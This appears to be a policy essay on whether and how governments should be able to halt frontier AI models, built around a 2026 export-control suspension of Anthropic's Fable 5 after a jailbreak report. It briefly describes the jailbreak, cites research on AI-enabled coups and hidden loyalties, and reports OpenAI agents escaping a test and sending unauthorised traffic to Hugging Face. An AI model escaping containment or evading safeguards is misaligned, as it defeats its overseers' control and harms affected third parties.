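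On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to selected partners. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Amazon's researchers soon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 past these safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on 11 June. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

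The next day officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. By the company's account, they called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a threat they did not describe. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic would now need a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, in the United States or abroad. Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's country. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m.

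Officials said they were concerned that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. They did not release the letter, but Bloomberg published it on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, though Perez, writing in October, still describes it as unpublished. Lutnick cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China, and a provision for interim controls on emerging technology. He did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled, or why a rule about particular countries should bar every foreigner. According to Perez, the government had disclosed no specific national-security finding.

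Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that recalling models over such findings would halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Three less capable models found the same flaws. Fable 5 had shown how to exploit only one flaw, and all eight models Anthropic tried could do the same. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had only asked questions that defenders ordinarily ask.

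The officials considered Mythos more dangerous than any rival's model, and they wanted any model at that level to go through the administration before release so that the government could first harden its own systems. One official told Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Officials also accused the company of failing to honour the voluntary testing order that Trump had signed ten days earlier. A source familiar with their thinking said that Anthropic had initially responded to the Amazon report by saying it would do nothing, and that a fix or a pause would have avoided the episode. A White House official said the Pentagon dispute was unrelated and that "our hands were tied".

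Anthropic denies refusing to resolve the problem and says it told the government about the release several times and received explicit approval. Most of this comes from unnamed people with a stake in the story, so it is hard to say who is right about the conversations. The technical dispute is a little clearer. Anthropic's comparison suggests that what Amazon had extracted was commonplace, but it doesn't show how far a determined attacker could have pushed the same method with a stronger model, which an official worried about Mythos would want to know. However, Anthropic says that Commerce's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the old and new safeguards and judged both extraordinarily strong.

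On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so the episode still inconveniences users slightly.

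### Whether export law fits

The Commerce Department regularly sends companies private letters telling them that a particular sale needs a licence. Until June it had used them for things such as chip-making equipment bound for China. The June letter was new in its breadth, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

The legal difficulty is whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer but not the model's weights or source code. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and in 2016 it said that a technology is not released merely because someone could access it. The government's best reply concerns distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers.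 Anthropic itself has complained of Chinese laboratories doing this. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the argument is still weak because the export rules exclude object code (the machine-readable form of a program) from the rule on foreigners in the United States, even though people can, with effort, reconstruct source code from it.

Legion LegalTech, a customer that lost access, sued to overturn the directive on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

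### OpenAI's delayed release

In late June, while Anthropic was still negotiating, OpenAI put off the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited the model to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not object to extensive safety testing, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI released the model in July.

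OpenAI cooperated under voluntary agreements with the Commerce Department's testing office, as Perez notes, but the request came within two weeks of the Anthropic order. A person familiar with that order had already told Axios that it amounted to a licensing regime because no company would now defy the White House. It is impossible to know whether OpenAI would have agreed without that example. The case weakens the theory that officials in June wanted only to punish Anthropic.

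### How a safety power can serve other ends

Retaliation is the abuse with the best evidence. In the Pentagon case, a court found it on a record that included officials' own emails and public posts. In the June case, it is only suspected. In Anthropic's favour, the government had never before used export controls against a particular frontier model, and officials complained to Axios as much about the company's attitude as about its software. But the warning came from outside the government, several companies repeated it, and officials let the models return once Anthropic had changed its safeguards. Such cases are hard to judge when the trigger for government action is vague. Every frontier model can be jailbroken to some extent, so an official who may act on any jailbreak can choose which company to target.

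Halting a model can also help its developer's rivals. While Fable 5 was offline, its customers had reason to try other companies' models, and a competitor that understood this could report a rival's flaws and keep quiet about its own. Nobody has shown that this happened in June. Amazon is an unlikely suspect because it has at least $13 billion invested in Anthropic, and Jassy told Bessent that all the leading models worried him. Governments can also favour some organisations by choosing who keeps access. When only approved organisations can use the best tool for finding software flaws, they can secure their systems before their competitors can.

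Officials may also use the power to extract cooperation. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he listed what Anthropic had agreed to, including work with the government on standards and releases for future models. He also reserved the right to reconsider if the company broke its commitments, according to Frenkel and Swanson in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*. Anthropic separately promised government testers earlier access to its models and significant computing power. Much of this is sensible, and some of it continued existing work. But Anthropic wanted its products back, and it accepted something close to the compulsory approval that Trump had declined to authorise in his June order.

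Threats of this kind can work even when they are unlawful. A company that cares only about expected losses will comply whenever complying costs less than the probability that officials would carry out the threat multiplied by what the halt would cost before a court could intervene. If a halt would cost $900 million and there is a one-in-five chance of it, the company will accept any demand that costs less than $180 million. A strong legal case helps only if it makes officials less likely to act or courts quicker to respond. Lin's first order blocking the Pentagon's measures came on 26 March, four weeks after Trump's announcement, and Fable 5's entire suspension lasted less than four weeks.

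The gravest possibility is that someone uses the state's power over AI developers to gain control of the technology itself. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, examines this possibility. The report argues that anyone seizing power has so far needed many people to cooperate, and soldiers can refuse to fire and officials can refuse to carry out orders. Sufficiently capable AI systems could do those jobs instead, which would remove the check. The report identifies three main dangers: a leader could deploy AI workers loyal only to that leader, somebody could build hidden loyalties into widely used systems, and a small group could gain exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities.

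The power to halt a model bears most directly on the risk of exclusive access. An official acting in bad faith could use the FRONTIER Act's partial order to shut a model off for the public, the press and the opposition while a favoured agency kept using it. Invoking the Defense Production Act, as the government threatened to do, would have been a more direct route to control, since it would have forced Anthropic to hand over its model with no limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons. Nothing in the court record suggests that Hegseth was planning anything like what Davidson and his colleagues describe, and he maintained that all uses would be lawful. Their argument is also about systems more capable than those of 2026, but it shows drafters that the danger may come from the official who gives the order.

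### Emergency powers in other fields

Governments have long had powers to act first and justify themselves later. Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared countries' constitutions by how easy it is to declare an emergency and how much extra power the declaration brings. About nine in ten constitutions have emergency provisions. In *You Don't Always Get What You'd Expect* (2018), they found that the more power these provisions give the executive, the more people die in natural disasters, after allowing for how severe the disasters were. The result surprised them, and they thought the most plausible explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext to enlarge their own power.

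*When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (2020) examined government responses to terrorism. Governments were more likely to declare an emergency after more attacks but less likely in election years, presumably because emergencies are unpopular. Repression generally increased after a declaration. Countries already under an emergency also went on to suffer more attacks, which casts doubt on whether emergency powers worked.

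In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that democratic decline was 75 per cent more likely under a state of emergency.

These are correlations, and some of the pattern must come from the kind of government that declares emergencies, since a leader who already wants to weaken the courts can use an emergency to do it. Suspending civil liberties across a country is also a much larger step than suspending a product. The finding on disasters applies best to AI, because it concerns how the power is designed. The public was not better protected where emergencies were easy to declare and gave the executive large benefits.

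The American record shows how time limits can fail. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and Congress must consider every six months whether to end it. Congress largely ignored that duty for decades. The emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 is still in force because every president since has renewed it, and more than forty others are also in force. The Act originally let Congress end an emergency without the president's agreement. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress could not use that kind of power, and Congress replaced it with a resolution that the president can veto. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions. Congress ended the Covid-19 emergency in 2023, about a month before the Biden administration planned to.

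When the main export statute lapsed in 2001, President George W. Bush declared an emergency to keep export controls in force. The controls rested largely on that emergency until Congress passed a new statute in 2018, which Lutnick relied on against Anthropic.

### The case for a lawful halting power

Many critics of the June directive still concluded that officials should have the power to halt models. Just Security pointed out that, without broader AI safety rules, Commerce may have only one-off private directives to use. On the night it withdrew its models, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent statutory process.

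A government that believes a model is dangerous will look for a way to stop it, and laws written for other purposes lack the right safeguards. In June, export law did not hold Commerce to the findings, conditions for resuming and deadlines that the FRONTIER Act would impose. Hoefer (2026) adds in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that each improvised decision becomes a precedent for the next, until companies are following rules that no legislature debated.

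Governments can also act openly when they improvise with laws not written for AI. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority used a privacy law to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country. The authority published its order and then a list of conditions for lifting it, and the service returned in about four weeks.

If the state has no power to halt AI systems, that decision stays with the companies. Anthropic chose which organisations could use Mythos, and OpenAI ran the July test from which its agents escaped. Voters cannot remove executives, who have their own reasons to keep a profitable model running. Davidson and his colleagues describe dangers from a company's own leaders, who could build secret loyalties into a model more easily than any official could.

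This argument is persuasive about the need for a law but less persuasive about how much the law would prevent. A new statute would add to officials' existing powers unless it barred them from using those powers. Even under the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause, an official could cite espionage or military supply as grounds for acting. Neither that bill nor Anthropic's draft would clearly have stopped Hegseth, who was acting as a customer.

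Developers also have some protection when officials use a law that doesn't fit the action they want to take. Lin could strike down the Pentagon's designation partly because Congress had defined a supply chain risk and Anthropic did not meet the definition. Lawyers could call the June directive shaky because it relied on a law about exports. A statute that let the government halt any model whenever it thought this "necessary and appropriate", the wording of the EU's Article 93, would give judges much less to hold officials to.

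## Do safeguards against abuse make a halt too slow?

A government deciding whether to stop a frontier model can halt a safe one, as Anthropic says happened in June, or leave a dangerous one running. Most safeguards against state abuse make the first error less likely, and many of them make the second more likely.

If a court must approve an order first, no official can halt a model alone out of spite, but a dangerous model keeps running while the judge reviews the case. A high standard of evidence prevents halts based on hunches. It also blocks action on new dangers, because strong evidence often arrives only after someone has been harmed. A narrow trigger, such as the list of past incidents in the AI Kill Switch Act, makes it hard for officials to invent a reason to act, but it also stops them from responding to dangers the drafters didn't foresee. Time limits end a mistaken halt without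 a lawsuit, though they also end a justified one if an overworked agency misses the renewal date. Requiring officials to use the least restrictive measure that works reduces the harm to customers, but officials may spend the first day disabling one capability when they should have shut down the whole model.

How much these safeguards cost depends largely on how long each step takes.

### A worked example

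Suppose officials suspect that a model is dangerous, and let p be the probability that they are right. The numbers here are invented. If the model is dangerous, each day it runs carries a 2 per cent chance of a $10 billion loss, an expected loss of $200 million a day. If it is safe, each day of a halt costs its developer and users $50 million.

Under prior review, a court takes two days and then halts the model only if it is dangerous. The cost is two days of exposure to a dangerous model:

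400p (in millions of dollars)

Under later review, an official halts the model at once, and a court lifts the order after ten days if the model is safe. The cost is ten days of a wrongful halt:

500(1 − p)

The immediate order has the lower expected loss when 500(1 − p) < 400p, which means 500 < 900p, or p > 0.556, so officials would need to be about 56 per cent sure of the danger. If the later review takes two days instead of ten, the condition becomes 100(1 − p) < 400p, and the threshold falls to 20 per cent.

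More generally, if prior review takes A days and later review takes B days, the threshold is 50B / (50B + 200A). The table shows the threshold for several review speeds.

| | Later review takes 2 days | 10 days | 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior review takes 6 hours | 67% | 91% | 98% |
| Prior review takes 1 day | 33% | 71% | 92% |
| Prior review takes 2 days | 20% | 56% | 85% |

Asking a judge first is nearly always worthwhile if the judge can rule within six hours. Federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders that quickly, which helps the case for Anthropic's draft bill. If the judge needs two days to understand the evidence, an immediate order is better, provided somebody reviews it soon afterwards. The last column shows the longest a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could run before a developer could bring an ordinary court challenge. If review took that long, officials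 would need to be 85 per cent sure to justify acting without a judge.

The calculation also affects how much evidence the law should require. When both reviews take two days, officials should act on a one-in-five chance of danger, and requiring that danger be more likely than not would prevent many worthwhile halts. That stricter standard is about right when the later review takes ten days. Quick review therefore lets a legislature set a lower standard of evidence without increasing the total losses from wrongful halts.

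Several assumptions produce these figures:

- Halting a dangerous model costs nothing. If its users also lose $50 million a day, the thresholds in the two main cases rise from 56 to 62.5 per cent and from 20 to 25 per cent.
- The possible loss is $10 billion. At $100 billion, the 56 per cent threshold drops to 11 per cent.
- The daily risk stays constant, and the daily chances simply add up. This is nearly exact over two days.
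- The company obeys at once.
- The reviewer always gets the answer right. A ten-day review may be more accurate than a two-day one, and accuracy is valuable here. If a reviewer wrongly clears a dangerous model and it runs for another 100 days, it has an 87 per cent chance of causing the loss. Cutting the reviewer's rate of such mistakes from 10 to 5 per cent would save about $430 million whenever the danger is real, roughly what two days of delay costs.
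- Officials estimate p honestly, and their power to act at once doesn't tempt them to issue more orders.

Critics of state power reject the last assumption. An official who can halt any model immediately may halt more of them on weaker grounds, so a smaller share of the halted models would be dangerous. The threat of an order also gives officials leverage over companies whose models they never halt, and the example does not account for that leverage.

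### How aviation regulators act first

Under the U.S. Code, a head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) who believes an emergency exists may issue immediate orders "with or without notice", but must then begin a proceeding about the emergency at once. Those affected have 60 days to petition a federal appeals court.

The FAA used this power on 13 March 2019 to ground the Boeing 737 MAX, three days after the second of two crashes that killed 346 people in total. It barred American airlines from flying the aircraft but let planes already in the air finish their journeys. It acted before anyone had established the cause, but Perez notes that it was still the last of the world's main aviation regulators to do so. China had grounded the aircraft two days earlier and the European regulator one day earlier. The FAA didn't have to wait for a judge, so its delay came from its own reading of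 the evidence.

The 737 MAX stayed on the ground for 20 months. The FAA lifted the grounding order once it had specified the changes every plane needed before flying again. It had handled the Boeing 787 the same way in 2013, after two battery incidents, by requiring airlines to modify the battery system first. Neither order had an expiry date. Under the FRONTIER Act's timetable, a halt as long as the 737 MAX grounding would have needed a final order and six renewals, each with new findings. That is a modest burden for an agency that still believes the danger is real, and it would keep a halt from continuing after the agency had stopped considering whether it was needed.

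Emergency orders against individual pilots, mechanics and operators provide better evidence on reversals. *FAA's Use of Emergency Orders to Revoke or Suspend Operating Certificates* (1998), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, examined 3,742 such cases that closed in fiscal years 1990 to 1997. In more than three-quarters of them, the holder lost the certificate permanently or temporarily. Only 52 ended in a reversal, and the FAA dropped another 170 because it found no violation or too little evidence, together about 6 per cent of the cases.

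A low reversal rate could mean that the FAA chose its cases well, and its officials told GAO that they were reluctant to act without clear evidence. It could also mean that reviewers had little power to question the orders. Experience with a reform in 2000 supports the second explanation, at least in part. After the FAA grounded Bob Hoover, a famous aerobatic pilot whom several doctors had found fit to fly, Congress let people in his position ask a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), to rule on whether an emergency existed. NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals* explains that the petitioner has two days to file, the board has five days to rule, and a hearing on the whole case takes place within 30 days.

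In the reform's first six months, 24 people petitioned and none of them won, according to AVweb's *The "Hoover Dam"*. Six failed on procedural grounds. In the other cases the judge had to assume that everything the FAA alleged was true. One petitioner, an airline dispatcher, had sent the FAA certified details of her training and heard nothing for about five months before it suspended her. The judge called the silence "quite dismaying" but upheld the order. In another case the alleged violations were 17 months old, and the judge held that a serious matter could be an emergency even if it was not particularly urgent.

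Twenty-four petitions before one judge is a small sample, and the article argues for changing the law. But the judge told its author that, because he couldn't review the facts, he could hardly imagine a case in which he would grant a petition. NBAA (2012), a business-aviation association, reported that the board kept the assumption in its 2012 rules. AOPA's *Final rule hones NTSB role in enforcement appeals* reports that judges may now consider evidence from the person contesting the order. A review of a halted AI model could fail in the same way if a court had to accept the government's account of what the model can do.

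The aviation record also suggests that review is often the smaller part of the delay. The FAA issued half of the orders GAO studied more than about four months after it learned of the violation, and a few more than two years after. The holders could keep flying or repairing aircraft in the meantime. Courts and boards did not cause this delay, because nobody could contest an order before the FAA issued it.

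Emergency exceptions can also encourage agencies to declare emergencies. The pilots' association AOPA, in *The FAA is declaring emergencies to get priority handling from the NTSB*, accuses the FAA of investigating slowly and then seeking emergency revocation to get around a rule against stale complaints. The FRONTIER Act's exception to advance notice would create the same temptation, which is a reason for a reviewer to check any claim of urgency separately.

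### Nuclear plants, banks and oil rigs

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can also make an order effective immediately when public health or safety requires it. The operator can request a full hearing and, before that, ask a board of the agency's own judges to set aside the order's immediate effect. The board must uphold the order if there is "adequate evidence", a phrase the FRONTIER Act also uses and a standard similar to what police need for an arrest. The order stays in force while the board decides and, if the board sides with the operator, until the commissioners rule. In March 1987 the Commission shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators slept on duty, and the plant did not restart until 1989. There appears to be no published count of how often boards set such orders aside.

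Bank regulators close failing banks without court approval, usually on a Friday so that another bank can reopen the branches on Monday. California's regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank on the morning of 10 March 2023, a day after depositors had tried to withdraw $42 billion. The owners of a national bank have 30 days to sue, but by then another bank has normally taken over its deposits. Courts have rarely undone a closing. After regulators seized Franklin Savings in Kansas in 1990, a federal judge ordered them to return it, but an appeals court reversed the order the following year.

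Review after a bank is sold can do little for its owners, so banking law puts its main safeguard in the conditions for closing the bank. Under a 1991 statute, once a bank's tangible equity falls to 2 per cent of its assets, regulators have 90 days to put it into receivership or conservatorship unless they can justify another course. Congress wrote this rule after regulators let insolvent savings institutions stay open through the 1980s. It limits officials' discretion both to close a healthy bank and to leave a failing one open.

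The Swiss regulator FINMA's supervision of Credit Suisse shows why the second limit matters. FINMA had broad powers over the bank, used many of them and voiced concerns for years, but it never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), which argues for giving named people authority to stop AI systems, cites the case as a warning about powers that officials hold but don't use.

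Frontier AI has no equivalent of a bank's capital ratio. Test scores can measure some dangerous skills, but a regulator can't infer from a good score how likely harm is, and the developer usually runs the test. A legislature could still require officials to give a reasoned decision within a set number of days after an independent evaluator refers a model to them. Officials would still make the judgement, but they could not avoid it by saying nothing.

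Under other American laws, officials go to court first. A federal workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger can only warn people and recommend that the Labor Secretary ask a judge for an order. Under the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator may sue for an immediate order and, if a lawsuit isn't practicable, may issue its own order for up to 60 days. This mixed design suits AI fairly well, because in the worked example it is better for a judge to decide if one can rule within hours, and for an official to decide otherwise. Its weakness is that officials decide when going to court is impracticable.

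A court can also strike down a halt because it is too broad. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A federal judge blocked the suspension, finding that the department had assumed every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew its order and issued another with the same effect. The judge held it in contempt, but an appeals court reversed him because his injunction covered only the first order. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. The FRONTIER Act's rule on repeat provisional orders guards against an agency replacing a blocked order in this way.

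Software can make it easier to use a narrower remedy than a halt. In 2023 the American road-safety regulator's recall of two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature was done by online update, and no cars had to be taken out of use. A developer can sometimes correct a model in the same way, but only if it knows what is wrong.

### Proposed checks on a halting order

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend, with a fast right of appeal. They designed it for a supervisor who works inside a laboratory under contract, but a state could use the same arrangement. If officials needed the body's agreement to halt a model for more than two days, the example's 20 per cent threshold would apply. A halt would also end unless the body confirmed it, whereas under the AI Kill Switch Act a company that gets no answer from the Secretary of Homeland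 Security stays halted.

That default is dangerous if the body is slow, since each extra day exposes the public to an expected loss of $200 million in the example. A drafter could let the body extend an order once, for a day or two, to finish reading the evidence. The body would also need technical staff, security clearances and somebody on duty at weekends. The aviation cases suggest its independence would matter little unless it could question the government's facts.

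Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, proposed a different check on emergency powers after terrorist attacks in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). The executive could act alone for a week or two, after which a majority of the legislature would have to approve. Each later extension of about two months would need a larger majority, rising from 60 per cent to 70 and then 80. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, with a simple majority for the first extension of an emergency and 60 per cent for later ones. The American National Emergencies Act, by contrast, leaves the burden on those who want an emergency to end.

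The proposal works badly for an order against a single model. A legislature can't weigh technical evidence quickly, much of that evidence would be secret, and its members would face lobbying from the company and its rivals. At the 80 per cent stage, 21 senators could restore a model that was still dangerous. A model that can design a pathogen doesn't lose the ability after six months, whereas the threat after an attack often recedes. The proposal fits broad measures better, such as a pause on all training above a certain scale, where the main question is political and the danger of a permanent emergency is greater.

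A compensation rule would make the government pay when it halts a safe model. Ackerman proposed similar payments for innocent people whom the state detains in an emergency. In the example, the government would owe $500 million after a mistaken ten-day halt, or $100 million after a two-day one, so it would have a reason to arrange quick reviews. Compensation would also make threats less effective, because a company that expects to be paid has less to lose by refusing an improper demand.

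But an agency that must compensate developers for wrongful halts out of its own budget, and pays nothing when it fails to stop a disaster, will hesitate too long. Paying from general funds would weaken this effect. The law would also have to define a wrongful halt. At a 20 per cent threshold, up to four in five orders might turn out to concern safe models even though each order was sensible when issued, so compensating every mistake could be costly. Compensating only for unreasonable orders would be cheaper but would leave most developers with their losses. A reasonable compromise would be to pay developers part of their loss after any mistaken halt and all of it after an unlawful one, but nothing if they had withheld relevant information. The US government already pays farmers for animals it destroys to control disease, partly so that they have less reason to hide an outbreak.

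Of the safeguards, publishing reasons delays a halt the least, because an official can halt a model in the morning and publish an explanation the next day. An official who must state the facts, the legal basis and the conditions for lifting the order can't easily change the justification later, as the government did in the Pentagon case. But a full explanation may show attackers how to exploit the model. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose publishing that each decision was made and what its outcome was, while leaving the evidence with the supervisor. They would also have the supervisor record its decisions not to act, and have others review them. Most other safeguards apply only after somebody orders a halt, so this review is one of the few that could reveal a dangerous model that officials left alone.

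### Limits in the US Constitution

The Constitution's guarantee of due process usually entitles people to a hearing before the government takes something from them. Since 1976 the Supreme Court has weighed the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and how far more procedure would reduce it, and the government's interest. This test is close to the two-error calculation. In emergencies the Court has repeatedly accepted a hearing afterwards, as with the seizure of a savings association in 1947 and orders closing dangerous mines in 1981. In 1988 it accepted a wait of up to 90 days for a suspended bank official's hearing and decision. An immediate halting order is therefore probably constitutional if a real emergency justifies it and a meaningful hearing follows. In the Pentagon case, however, Judge Lin held that Anthropic should have had a fair process first.

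Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider the due process risk negligible for a licensing system that requires approval before release. They still advise Congress to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A company whose product millions of people already use has more to lose than one awaiting approval, and a court would probably expect more procedure before or soon after a halt.

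The free speech question is less settled. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model and the text that people use it to produce, but not the model's weights. The main case on software arose in the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. A district court treated his code as speech. According to Mark and Scher, the appeals court declined to extend this to object code, which communicates nothing to a human reader, and the case never produced a binding precedent.

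Courts are hostile to prior restraints, orders that block speech before it happens. Mark and Scher expect courts to uphold limits on releasing a model if the scheme has enough procedural protection. They expect much more trouble for a government that classifies AI research as secret, because it would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

In a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to go to court promptly and prove its case, and allowed only a brief restraint in the meantime. If judges applied that procedural protection to AI models, the FRONTIER Act's wait of up to 45 days for ordinary court review would be hard to defend. An order that lapsed within days unless the government persuaded a judge would be much easier to defend, and in the worked example it would also cost less.

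With or without safeguards, Congress has to create the power to order a halt. Mark and Scher explain that under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to clearly authorise any agency decision of great economic or political importance. They also warn that agencies write rules more slowly than AI develops. A statute could reduce that problem by setting out the emergency procedure itself, so that officials could use the power before the detailed rules were ready.

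### Would a mandated switch stop a real emergency?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that any of this would help. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he calls it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law quickly enough against a cyber intrusion. He also expects companies to settle for the government's minimum standard when they might otherwise have competed on safety, and points out that American law doesn't govern Chinese systems. He worries more about the abuse of a switch over a communications technology. Congress considered an "internet kill switch" in 2010 and dropped it, partly because it threatened speech and partly because central control would create a single point of failure.

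The July attack on Hugging Face supports him on speed. OpenAI's engineers had seen some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July, according to the United Nations scientific panel on AI that Rosenbacke and colleagues cite. In the worked example, a dangerous model that runs unnoticed for 60 days has a 70 per cent chance of causing the $10 billion loss. Two days of court review add about 4 per cent. Improving detection would therefore do more for public safety than removing the judge, and it doesn't require giving officials any power they could abuse.

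Stopping the model may not stop the harm either. Perez identifies six places where someone could interrupt an AI agent: the model, its connections to outside tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the processors and the power supply. Different companies often control them. Instructions the model has already issued may continue to run after it stops, and no switch can recall a payment or restore a deleted database. Attackers could also take over a remote switch, so he would require proof of who sent each stop command and that the sender had the authority to give it.

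Thierer's objection is weaker when an emergency unfolds more slowly. Fable 5 was offline a day after the Treasury Secretary heard about its flaw. If testers found that a model could help an amateur make a pathogen, the danger might last for weeks, and a state order could prevent most of it. Some developers would withdraw such a model themselves, and the order would apply to those that refused.

When an attack unfolds in minutes, the developer, the cloud provider and the victim are the ones able to act, as Hugging Face showed in July. Companies in that position need working controls and clear legal permission to use them without waiting for an official. A judge or a Secretary could then decide within days whether the system should stay off.

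## Can regulators work closely with AI companies without being captured by them?

An official who must decide whether a frontier model should stay off needs advice from people who understand it, and most of those people work for companies that build such models. Hatheway (2026) reports in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power is in private hands and that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into private companies. A regulator will probably judge models badly if it keeps its distance from developers, but if it works with them every day, it may come to depend on them or to see risks as they do.

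### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation, as a rule, is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The state can do things for companies that they cannot do for themselves, such as paying subsidies, fixing prices, hampering substitute products and keeping out competitors. Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to try to control entry. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not approved a new trunk carrier since it was created in 1938.

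He also tested whether economic interests could explain the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railways. Limits were stricter where railways carried freight over the short distances at which trucks competed best, and looser where farmers owned more trucks and roads were better. Together these factors explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. But a regulator who cared only about the public would also allow heavier trucks on better roads, so the result doesn't show that the industry got everything it wanted.

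On Stigler's view, almost any rule that helps a company can look like capture. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) sets a stricter standard, under which regulation is captured only if it is repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the industry's "by the intent and action of the industry itself". As The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* explains, anyone alleging capture must therefore say which policies would serve the public, then show that the actual policy differs and that the industry caused the difference, rather than, for example, a mistake by an overworked agency.

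Moss and Carpenter also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, regulation serves the public less well than it could but still does more good than harm. Strong capture leaves the public worse off than it would be without the regulation, and they suspect it is far less common. On this view, industry influence in an AI agency would be a reason to repair the agency, and only sometimes to abolish it.

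### Why contact is both useful and risky

Reiss (2014) defends close relationships between agencies and companies, arguing that they give the agency better information, increase compliance and help it avoid rules with unintended consequences, while hostile relationships can end very badly. This applies strongly to frontier AI, because a developer's staff know which tests a model failed during training and may know that a published score understates what the model can do.

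The same contact lets companies influence officials without bribing anyone. An agency that can't design its own test will probably adopt the developer's, and then measure only the dangers the developer thought of. Staff who move between the two sides take their assumptions with them, and an official who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason not to annoy it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) identifies three conditions that make capture more likely: fast technical change, companies that know more than their regulators, and concentrated resources. It treats AI as a prime example.

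Safety rules that protect the public can also shut out competitors. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of American drug approval, whose costs large firms can bear more easily than small innovators. The state laws on frontier AI reduce this problem by applying their heaviest requirements only to large developers. Requiring every developer to obtain a licence before training a model would put small developers at a disadvantage again.

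### Strong regulators and independent ones

Companies have more to gain from capturing a stronger regulator. Lobbying benefits a company as long as it spends less than the value of a favourable decision multiplied by the increase in its chance of getting that decision. Suppose, hypothetically, that lobbying raises the chance by ten percentage points. If the agency can only excuse the company from a reporting duty that costs $5 million, the company gains by spending up to $500,000. If the agency can delay a rival's release for three months, and the delay is worth $2 billion to the company, it gains by spending up to $200 million.

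Reducing a regulator's discretion protects the public without weakening the agency. The banking rule that ties closure to a bank's equity gives regulators great power but leaves little to lobby about in any one case. Banks can still lobby over the rule itself and over how to measure equity. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act leaves the decision to order a halt to the Secretary of Commerce's judgement, so persuasion could matter a great deal.

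Legislatures often protect regulators from politicians by giving them fixed terms and limiting the grounds for dismissal. The Pentagon's retaliation against Anthropic shows why people want such protection for AI regulators. But Georgetown Law's *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive* points out that members of Congress must keep their voters' support, whereas unelected regulators' careers may depend on pleasing the industry. Regulators who can't be dismissed over policy may end up hearing mostly from the companies.

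The Civil Aeronautics Board was independent in that its members had six-year terms, but it still protected established airlines for four decades. Elected politicians ended that protection. Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings on the board, President Carter appointed a chairman who wanted competition, and Congress took away the board's control over market entry in 1978.

The two House bills on halting models instead give that power to cabinet secretaries, whom the president can dismiss at will. This makes the secretaries answerable to an elected president but doesn't insulate them from companies, whose executives can call them directly, as Amazon's chief executive did before the June directive.

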